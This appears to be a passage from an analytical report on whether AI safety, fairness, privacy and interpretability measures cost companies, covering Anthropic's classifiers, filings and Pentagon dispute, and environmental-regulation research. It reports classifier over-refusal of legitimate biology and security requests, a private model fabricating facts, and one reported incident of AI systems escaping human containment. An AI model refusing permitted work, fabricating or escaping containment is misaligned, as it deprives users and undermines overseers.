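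Giving up accuracy wouldn't resolve the conflict between calibrating scores and giving harmless people in different groups equal scores on average. If everyone received their group's average risk as a score, the scores would still be calibrated, and harmless people in the riskier group would still score higher than those in the other group. A developer has to choose between these two ethical demands, and the claim that "fairness is free" leaves unclear which one is meant.

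### Is the interpretability trade-off a myth?

An *interpretable* model has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. A *black box* is too complicated to follow, or its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth "that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". This claim allows for a trade-off in some cases, and it is mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table of defendants' ages and prior offences.

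The best-known example is a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that such a long questionnaire also leads to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain a mistake.

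COMPAS is a weak comparison, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin's stronger evidence is that standard machine learning methods do about equally well at predicting reoffending.

The argument about shorter lists applies to interpretability too, since interpretable models are a subset of all models. Rudin answers that the data needn't stay the same. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models then helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is a real way to get a win-win, and it should work best where the data are messy and somebody has time to fix them.

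Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take more computing and expert work, and that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if its model were a rule anyone could copy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found an "interpretability tax" in training time, with methods that search for very compact models taking much longer. It compared interpretable methods only with one another, so its results can't show how much accuracy a black box would add.

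Other recent comparisons include black boxes, and they show that how closely an interpretable model matches a black box depends on the type of model. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods on seven datasets by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, came within 0.04 of the black box XGBoost on three datasets but trailed it by 0.15 to 0.62 on the other four. The paper's own interpretable neural network stayed within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and trailed it by 0.06 on the seventh.

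Black-box models for tabular data have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares models on 51 datasets and reports an Elo rating of 1747 for EXAONE-Tabular, a new large pretrained model. CatBoost, a leading older method, is rated 1394 even after tuning. By the usual Elo formula, EXAONE-Tabular would beat CatBoost in about 88% of comparisons, though a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

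*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts one of these pretrained models to show how much weight each known example had in a prediction. Average accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.8 to 82.9%, compared with 83.3% for the best version of the original. The paper calls this loss of up to half a point "negligible", and it is small. But the adapted model is less interpretable than Rudin's three rules, because a large neural network still determines which examples count as similar.

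### Interpretable language models

Rudin's evidence doesn't carry over to large language models, which work on raw text rather than a table of meaningful variables. The closest test comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on computer code while forcing most of their connections to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one connection in 1,000 was nonzero.

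This made the models much easier to understand. The researchers could trace how one model chose the correct closing quotation mark through nine connections. On a set of simple tasks, the parts of the model needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal overall ability. But for a model of fixed size, removing more connections reduced capability. Making the models larger improved this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

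Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar capability, both to train and to run. By Leike's measure of extra inference compute, that is a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of leading systems. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as challenging to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

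Researchers can instead study an ordinary model without changing it, which takes effort but doesn't reduce performance. Gao and colleagues have early results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one for this purpose. But Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies here, since an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users may not know when that happens.

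### What privacy costs

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that the result of a calculation would have been nearly as likely without any one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the calculation and S any set of possible results. Then

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

No method can avoid paying for this guarantee. Suppose a clinic publishes how many patients have a disease, and one patient's record decides whether the true number is 10 or 11. The clinic wants to publish the right number with probability at least p in either case. If δ is zero and it says "10" with probability p when that is true, it must also say "10" with probability at least p/e^ε when the truth is 11. That would be an error, so p/e^ε can't exceed 1 − p, which gives

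p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 2, the clinic can be right at most 88% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%, barely better than tossing a coin. An error of one patient hardly matters in a count of a million, so privacy reduces accuracy most for information based on a few records.

To train a model privately, developers limit how far each example can change the model's parameters and then add random noise to every update. The noise tends to drown out what the model would learn from only a few examples. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so including one sequence in the training data can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny added probability, δ.

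That guarantee protects sequences rather than people. Google's training data could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the factor grows to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak. In practice, however, Google gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and found none that it could continue from memory, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

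The loss of ability was large, especially on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma did worse than that on HellaSwag. But Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in its training data and design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between them.

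Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and had another model check each claim. VaultGemma's share of correct claims was 6 to 11 percentage points lower, depending on the topic. The private model made things up rather than just leaving out what it hadn't learned, so stronger privacy came at the expense of honesty, which is also a goal of AI ethics.

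Adding privacy only at a later stage of training reduced accuracy less. When Ramesh and colleagues trained an existing model on new articles, privacy lowered the share of correct claims by about 2.5 points for science topics and 4 to 6 points for AI topics, and the model's existing knowledge was largely unaffected. But this approach leaves the original training data unprotected. The loss of accuracy also didn't show up in a common measure of quality, because the private models often predicted the text of the articles better while getting more facts wrong.

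Differential privacy hurt the learning of rare facts most. In a small experiment with invented facts, a model trained without it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in total.

### Which costs better data can remove

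Interpretability requires little sacrifice for tables of meaningful variables, where a good modern method may lose half a point of accuracy and take longer to train. It requires a very large sacrifice for language models designed to be interpretable, although better methods could change that. Fairness requires little sacrifice when predictions are still crude, when the records understate one group's merits, or when the fairness rule requires only equal treatment of people who qualify. Better data help in all these cases.

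Statistical parity provably limits accuracy whenever the groups really differ in the outcome, and better data can't remove that limit, since the lender in the example already had perfect predictions. Differential privacy also provably limits accuracy. With more data, a model can learn broad patterns privately with less loss of accuracy, but the loss stays large for a fact found in only a few records, because differential privacy is designed to hide what those records contain.

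## Whether safety sells: AI products, customers and filings

A benchmark can show that a safeguard lowers accuracy by two points, but not whether any customers stop paying because of it. Customers mostly experience safeguards as refused requests, higher running costs and delayed models. AI companies have published figures for some of these effects, and their statements to customers and investors give an idea of how much they think the others cost them.

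### Refusals, compute and delay

Anthropic protects its Claude models with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous exchanges and stop the main model from answering. In a 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, its researchers reported that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The extra compute is a performance tax in Leike's sense, and more than twice the 10% he thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a redesigned system that added about 1% to compute and had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

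Much of the saving comes from no longer running the expensive check on everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage design for cybersecurity. A cheap probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic, and only the conversations it flags go to a full classifier. If the probe adds a fraction a to the cost of running the model, and sends a share q of the traffic to a classifier that would add b, the total overhead is

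a + qb

With b at 23.7% and q at 2%, the second stage adds less than half a percent of overhead. So the 2025 design was quite inefficient, and removing that inefficiency greatly reduced the safeguard's overhead, though it is still higher than with no classifier.

A refusal rate of 0.05% also averages over people with very different needs. In April 2026 Anthropic released the first model of its Mythos class only to a small group of organisations, the case Daniela Amodei cited as a conflict with what customers wanted. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5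 and Mythos 5*, that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. It also admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model for now.

The fallbacks must mainly affect biologists and security specialists. A novelist may never see one, although if every session had the same 5% chance of a fallback, someone with 20 sessions a week would have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Security specialists get very little from the upgrade, since Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

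The system card contains an unusually clean measurement of how much safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards, so differences in training can't explain a gap between them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is 5.1 points, or about 8% of Mythos 5.1's score. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for each model. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference, so its statistical significance is borderline. The previous pair of models differed in the same direction, 45% to 42%. Some of the tasks involve computational biology, so the classifiers are a plausible cause.

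Whether this loss leaves customers worse off depends on the baseline. A LessWrong review that shares the announcement's title, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos." Anthropic wouldn't have released the model without the safeguards, so customers would have used Opus 100% of the time instead of falling back to it 5% of the time. That is the right comparison for judging whether customers have reason to complain. But estimating what safety costs Anthropic requires a comparison with a company willing to sell the unrestricted model.

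Some drawbacks of safety measures don't show up in any score. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, to catch attacks spread over many requests. This conflicted with privacy, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written for corporate technology buyers, warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reported a backlash over limits on AI-research requests, which Anthropic had at first hidden from users. Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with visible ones.

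Even a short delay in releasing a model can reduce revenue when a company is growing quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months passed between the restricted release and the public one. Dario Amodei had told an interviewer in February that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. At that rate, revenue rises by about 21% a month, since 10^(1/12) is 1.21. Delaying all of that growth by one month would leave revenue 17% lower on any given date, and delaying it by two months would leave revenue 32% lower. Anthropic kept selling its other models in the meantime, so its actual loss was surely much smaller.

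### Loosening a safeguard that customers dislike

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and promised to interrupt customers less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. This is direct evidence that over-refusal loses business, although people who pay for a routing service are more willing than most to switch models. In the same release, Anthropic introduced a system meant to give business customers the equivalent of zero data retention while still letting the company police misuse.

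A company can reduce interventions by getting better at telling real threats from false alarms, or by allowing more. Anthropic did both for cybersecurity. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They also now let users search source code for security flaws, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders than to attackers. The classifiers still got the maximum score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity examples. The change therefore looks like an improvement on both goals over the June version, though a test can't detect a small loss when scores are already at the maximum.

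The biology figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as the same ones it deployed with Fable 5, which seems inconsistent with an 85% drop in interventions. It may have narrowed them between June and September. The starting number is undisclosed, so a biologist can't tell from the percentage how often the new model will hand over to the old one.

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic says it wanted a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. This fits Cotton-Barratt's guess that the safety tax rises with capability, though the example covers only one company and one kind of danger.

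On the same day, OpenAI gave its customers much less welcome news. It warned that the safeguards on Astra, a model it was about to release, might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop people's tasks. It would also limit Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* pointed out that both companies were preparing initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public, and had to reassure investors and governments at once. OpenAI's warning is believable because it could only put buyers off. It also followed an incident involving the AI-model repository Hugging Face. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the incident as an early case of AI systems escaping human containment. OpenAI had paused some of its work on models afterward,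 so it had already accepted delays for the sake of safety.

None of these announcements includes a figure for sales lost to the interruptions. But Anthropic's decision to reduce them suggests that it thought the strictness in June was driving customers away.

### The case that buyers reward safety

In December 2025 Daniela Amodei argued at a Wired event that the market would reward safe AI. The best support for her argument is an article Fortune published that month about Anthropic's success with business customers. Dario Amodei told its reporter that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety research and what companies want to buy. He reasons that a business that depends on consumers' attention has an incentive to make its product addictive, while one that sells to other businesses has an incentive to make it dependable. He therefore thinks Anthropic's choice to sell to businesses keeps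 its incentives aligned with safety.

The most useful evidence in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) comes from outside Anthropic. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, where a leak is expensive, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. These buyers gave safety as their reason for preferring Claude.

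Most of the other customers in the article had different reasons. The design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because it wrote better code. IBM wanted a model that could handle old programming languages such as COBOL. The drug company Novo Nordisk cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to 10–15 minutes, and Microsoft found Claude better at spreadsheets and slides. Kahn writes that Claude has won business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals", and adds that Amazon's investment and its huge cloud business brought Anthropic many of those customers.

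Anthropic's executives would object that reliability and safety can't be separated. Kate Jensen, who heads its business in the Americas, said that customers ask whether the model does what they told it to do. This is the identity claim again, with the same limits as in the spreadsheet example. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps the bank's data confidential, but it has no particular reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. It may even be mildly worse off if the model also refuses requests from the bank's medical research clients.

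A survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own investors are better evidence. They put revenue from selling software developers access to the companies' models at $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI. This shows that a company known for safety can compete, but not how much of the $3.1 billion came from its emphasis on safety.

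Ten weeks later Dario Amodei sounded less cheerful. He said that "all this safety stuff" made commercial pressure harder, and called the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible", according to Fortune. He has also said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would lose and stop existing as a company. These remarks deserve more weight than the claim about synergies, because Anthropic had announced a $30 billion fundraise the week before and a chief executive in that position would rather tell investors that safety doesn't hurt the business. But complaining about how hard it is to keep one's principles also advertises them, and Anthropic had just run a Super Bowl commercial criticising OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

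### What Anthropic tells investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a document called an S-1 that describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

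The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) conflicts with the idea that safety and profit are one goal. The company explains that it is a public benefit corporation and therefore has a legal duty to "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty would be unnecessary if those interests never conflicted. A majority of the board will also answer to a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake, which would be pointless if shareholders always wanted what was safest.

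Anthropic also lists its own views on safety as a business risk, warning that they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This risk comes from what the company says in public, not from benchmark scores or refusals. By December 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already attacked Anthropic for supporting regulation, accusing the company of exaggerating threats to get rules that would suit it.

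Anthropic describes its safeguards differently to customers and investors. In June it told customers that Fable 5's protections were robust enough for general release. In October it told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete", might be out of date and might fail, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also warned them that no insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the worst accident, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because a safeguard can be good enough for release and still fail sometimes. But a reader who saw only the June statement would be more confident in the safeguards than Anthropic is.

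Anthropic's S-1 is good evidence that its safety positions could have costs, but poor evidence of how large those costs would be. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk it knew about, but they hardly ever sue one for listing too many. Anthropic would therefore mention these costs whether it expected them to be large or tiny, much as some advocates would call a safeguard free whether or not it was. For that reason, the filing is not simply an honest counterpart to dishonest marketing.

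The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing errs in the opposite direction. He argues that the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, first of ten conclusions). If so, the company has an obvious motive, since people buying shares would prefer to hear that the costs are small.

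Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic gives so much space to what could go wrong for shareholders and so little to what could go wrong for everyone else. The imbalance comes from the form itself, because an S-1 covers harm to outsiders only insofar as it could affect the company through a lawsuit, a new law or a lost customer. Anyone who uses these filings to show that safety is profitable is therefore relying on documents that leave out most of the people safety protects.

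Google's parent company, Alphabet, has given investors a much shorter warning of the same type. Since its annual report for 2018, it has told them that AI products can raise ethical, technological and legal problems that damage its brands and reduce demand. That warning implies that unsafe products cost money, but a business case for safety would also need an estimate of what avoiding the problems costs.

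### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly lost a customer over an ethical commitment. The company refused to let the American military use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A month later the judges hearing a separate appeal split, but the majority let the designation stand. Anthropic has since requested a new hearing before all of that court's judges.

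The direct loss was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Its agreement with the Pentagon, signed in 2025, was worth up to $200 million, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures. The indirect loss could be far larger. In its S-1, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says that customers may delay buying, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan reports. A company that supplies the military has reason to hesitate before depending on a vendor with that label.

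Within days of the order, Claude also rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. People who had never needed a model for work downloaded one because they approved of what its maker had refused to do. This gain can't be weighed directly against the loss to show that refusing was profitable, because a chart position measures a few days of downloads of a free product, and Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses. Working out the balance would require knowing how many of those people went on to pay and how many companies quietly chose another supplier. The second number is especially hard to get because a company that never contacts Anthropic leaves no record.

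Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion when the dispute broke out. Third-quarter revenue scaled up the same way is about $67 billion. So the order didn't stop the company's growth, but total revenue doesn't show whether the company would have grown faster without it.

The episode fits the worth-it claim better than any win-win claim. Anthropic couldn't have known that strangers would reward it, and it held its position when doing so would probably lose it a very large customer. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, as the race models would predict of a competitor. Anthropic's losses also depended partly on which government was in office. A different administration might have accepted the same restrictions without a dispute, and Anthropic would then have lost almost nothing by holding to the same principle.

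### A promise Anthropic took back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its rules for handling the most serious risks from its models. The policy used to commit the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. Anthropic removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei's remarks about commercial pressure. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

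techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets the dates beside the company's valuation. The binding commitment existed when Anthropic was worth $4 billion, survived to $183 billion in September 2025 and disappeared at $380 billion. The blogger is careful to say that the dates don't prove that the valuation caused the change. They don't, since models became more capable and competition grew tougher over the same period, and either could explain it.

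The change is still evidence that Anthropic expected a pause to cost it money. A company that believed a pause would cost nothing would have no commercial reason not to promise one. Kaplan's explanation concerns safety as well as money. He argues that if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the world may end up no safer. But this argument also assumes that Anthropic would lose its place among the leading companies if it stopped, which is the dilemma the race models describe.

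The later filing follows the same pattern. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not other companies do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Evaluators cost much less than a pause, so this is roughly what one would expect from a company that pays for safety up to a limit it knows.

The policy change undermines the idea that safety and business had been "100% in alignment" until recently. It doesn't show that Anthropic stopped caring about safety once safety became expensive. Four months after the change, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it knew would frustrate paying users, and it had fought the Pentagon in the meantime.

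### Surveys on the returns to responsible AI

Surveys by consultancies appear to show that responsible AI benefits ordinary companies financially. In PwC's 2025 survey of American business leaders, about six in ten said that responsible AI improved returns on investment and efficiency. EY surveyed 975 senior executives worldwide the same year and reported that companies which monitored their AI in real time and had an oversight committee were 34% more likely to see better revenue growth and 65% more likely to see cost savings.

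PwC asked executives whether a programme worked, so the results are opinions about returns rather than measurements of them. Many of those executives will have approved the programme's budget, and the affect heuristic could then inflate their view of its benefits. A better test would compare the company's accounts before and after the programme, preferably alongside those of a similar company that did not have one.

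EY's comparison is better because it compares two groups of companies, but growth may lead companies to set up oversight committees, rather than the other way around. Suppose committees have no effect on revenue, and 100 of 200 companies are growing. Growing companies have money to spare, so 60 of them set up a committee, while only 40 of the other 100 do. The survey would find that 60 of the 100 companies with a committee are growing, compared with 40 of the 100 without one. Companies with a committee would be 50% more likely to be growing, a bigger difference than the one EY found, even though the committees had no effect. Good management could produce the same pattern by leading to both growth and committees. Studies of ESG ratings and profits have these flaws too.

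The firms that publish such surveys also sell advice on responsible AI. Their figures may still be accurate, but a consultancy that found no link between its service and its clients' profits would be unlikely to publicize that result, so the public is less likely to see unfavorable findings.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would settle only a narrow question. A bank's "responsible AI" means checking for bias, protecting customer data and monitoring systems for failures. Much of this prevents losses to the bank itself, as flood defences do in CDP's figures, so at least some of it very likely pays for itself. That is weak evidence about whether an AI developer earns back the cost of withholding a dangerous model for two months.

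### Why one company's growth can't settle the question

Anthropic is the main example given for the claim that safety sells, because it talks about safety more than its rivals and has grown extraordinarily fast. But it also had the best coding models for much of that time, a partnership with the largest cloud provider, and a focus on businesses when OpenAI was pursuing consumers. With only one company and at least four possible explanations, its growth could be attributed to any of them. Someone who believes that safety held Anthropic back could argue just as plausibly that the coding models would have sold even better without the refusals.

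The third quarter of 2026 shows why revenue growth is weak evidence about whether safety sells. Revenue rose by 45% over three months, which is fast for almost any other company but well below the roughly 78% a quarter needed to grow tenfold in a year. Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons: customers' objections to Fable's data retention, three Opus models that people disliked, a strong competitor in Astra, and perhaps the season. Only the first clearly results from safety measures. Hardly anyone who took fast growth as proof that safety sells will take slower growth as proof that it doesn't, though the reasoning is the same.

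Comparing more companies would help only a little, because there are perhaps half a dozen leading developers, and they differ in price, products, partners and politics as well as safety. A pattern across so few could easily be due to chance, as with the first seven models in Wang and colleagues' agent-safety tests.

A better test would look inside one company, at a safeguard that changed for some customers and not for others. Anthropic's September release comes close to providing one. Suppose that spending by biology companies rose by 12% in the two months after the change, while spending by law firms, which had rarely triggered the classifiers, rose by 7%. Economists would estimate the effect as the difference between the two changes:

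(12% − 7%) = 5 percentage points

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as the better model and the price cut on reused text. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace, which would be false if the new model were especially good at biology. That may be true of Fable 5.1, so law firms might not be the right comparison. Anthropic could get an even better estimate by first loosening the safeguard for a random half of its low-risk customers.

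Such an experiment would measure how much money false alarms cost the company. It couldn't show what a reputation for safety is worth, because that reputation would be the same for every customer. It would also leave out the benefit to the people the classifiers protect, most of whom have never bought a subscription.

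## Whether responsible business pays: ESG, environmental rules and energy saving

The claim that doing good is profitable for companies long predates commercial language models. Economists have tested it for more than thirty years, mostly by studying pollution and energy use, which are easier to measure than AI safety.

### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, a strategy professor at Harvard Business School, wrote in 1991 that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Most economists doubted this because they thought companies would already be cutting pollution if it were profitable. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, replied that managers have limited attention and poor information, so they miss many profitable improvements. Pollution is often material that a company bought and then threw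 away. Managers who are forced to measure it may also find ways to stop wasting it.

Porter and van der Linde made a more careful claim than many people remember. They said that well-designed rules can prompt innovation that "may partially or more than fully offset the costs" of complying. If the offset is only partial, the company still bears a net cost, so the rule isn't a win-win. They also denied that every strict rule pays for itself. This caution makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an expensive rule was badly designed.

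Their evidence was mostly case studies. When regulators made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, it redesigned the process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. The size of such savings can depend heavily on the baseline. One 3M plant spent $60,000 on switching to a water-based coating for tablets, which saved $15,000 a year in solvent. The plant also avoided buying $180,000 of pollution control equipment, so the switch immediately left 3M $120,000 better off than buying the equipment would have. But a company under no pressure to cut emissions wouldn't have bought the equipment. It would have needed four years of solvent savings to recover the $60,000, which is still a decent investment but a much less striking one.

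The broadest data came from INFORM, an environmental research group that studied 181 waste-reducing changes in 29 chemical plants. Only one raised costs overall. Of the 38 with data on payback time, nearly two-thirds recovered the investment within six months. But the sample includes only changes that the plants decided to make, so it leaves out any they priced and found too expensive. The plants named the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than they named regulation.

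Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied in the same issue of the same journal. They accepted that some rules save some companies money but called these "special cases". As The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises their reply, environmental rules applied to hundreds of thousands of American firms, so a few were almost bound to gain. Dow's story about the ponds was true, but officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had cited said that environmental protection was a significant net cost overall.

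Palmer and colleagues also compared national figures. In 1992 Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution, and the government estimated the resulting savings at under $2 billion. That estimate is probably too low. The economist Richard Morgenstern, writing for the Environmental Law Institute, pointed out that data on pollution control usually leave out its benefits to other parts of production. But the savings would have to be more than fifty times the estimate to cover the cost.

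### Innovation is easier to show than profit

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis. The *weak* version holds that environmental rules lead companies to innovate. The *narrow* version holds that flexible rules, such as a tax on emissions, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. The *strong* version holds that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying with the rule, and only this version is a win-win claim.

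Studies have generally supported the weak version. One early study found that a 1% rise in spending on pollution control was associated with a 0.15% rise in spending on research, and several later ones found more patents for environmental technology. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 58 papers, also concluded that regulation increases green innovation. This would be expected even if regulation were very expensive, because a company that has to cut emissions will pay engineers to find the cheapest way to do it, and their salaries are part of the cost of the regulation.

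The strong version has done much worse. The most complete test that Ambec and colleagues describe surveyed more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. It found that regulation encouraged innovation, and that the innovation improved business performance, but not enough to offset the regulation's direct harm. A study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec was more favourable. Stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, helped slightly in the second, and by the fourth had more than made up for the loss. Most earlier studies had compared rules and productivity in the same year, which would miss a delayed gain.

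Later reviews are inconclusive. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms. As Cohen and Tubb say, this is consistent with the strong version, but it is also consistent with rules that cost firms a little. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, reviewed 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022. Those papers confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the strong and narrow versions far more often than the weak one.

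The largest recent test comes from the European Central Bank. Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, in *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, followed nearly three million firms in six countries from 2003 to 2019. A large tightening of environmental policy cut productivity growth at highly polluting firms by about a third, on average, over five years. There were exceptions. Very large polluters had gained by the third year, apparently because they could raise money more easily and had more experience of research. Policies that subsidised green technology also raised productivity after a temporary loss, but then taxpayers were covering some of the cost. (The researchers had to estimate most firms' emissions from their accounts with a machine learning model, so some of the firms they call highly polluting may not be.)

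Even a measured gain in productivity may not mean that companies benefited. VoxChina's *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* reports that regulation raised productivity in Chinese industry partly because firms closed. Suppose three firms have productivity of 6, 9 and 12. A new rule lowers each firm's productivity by one point, and the weakest shuts down. The industry's average rises from 9 to 9.5, although the rule hurt every firm. The country could still benefit if the workers find better jobs, but this would not be a win-win because the owner of the closed firm loses.

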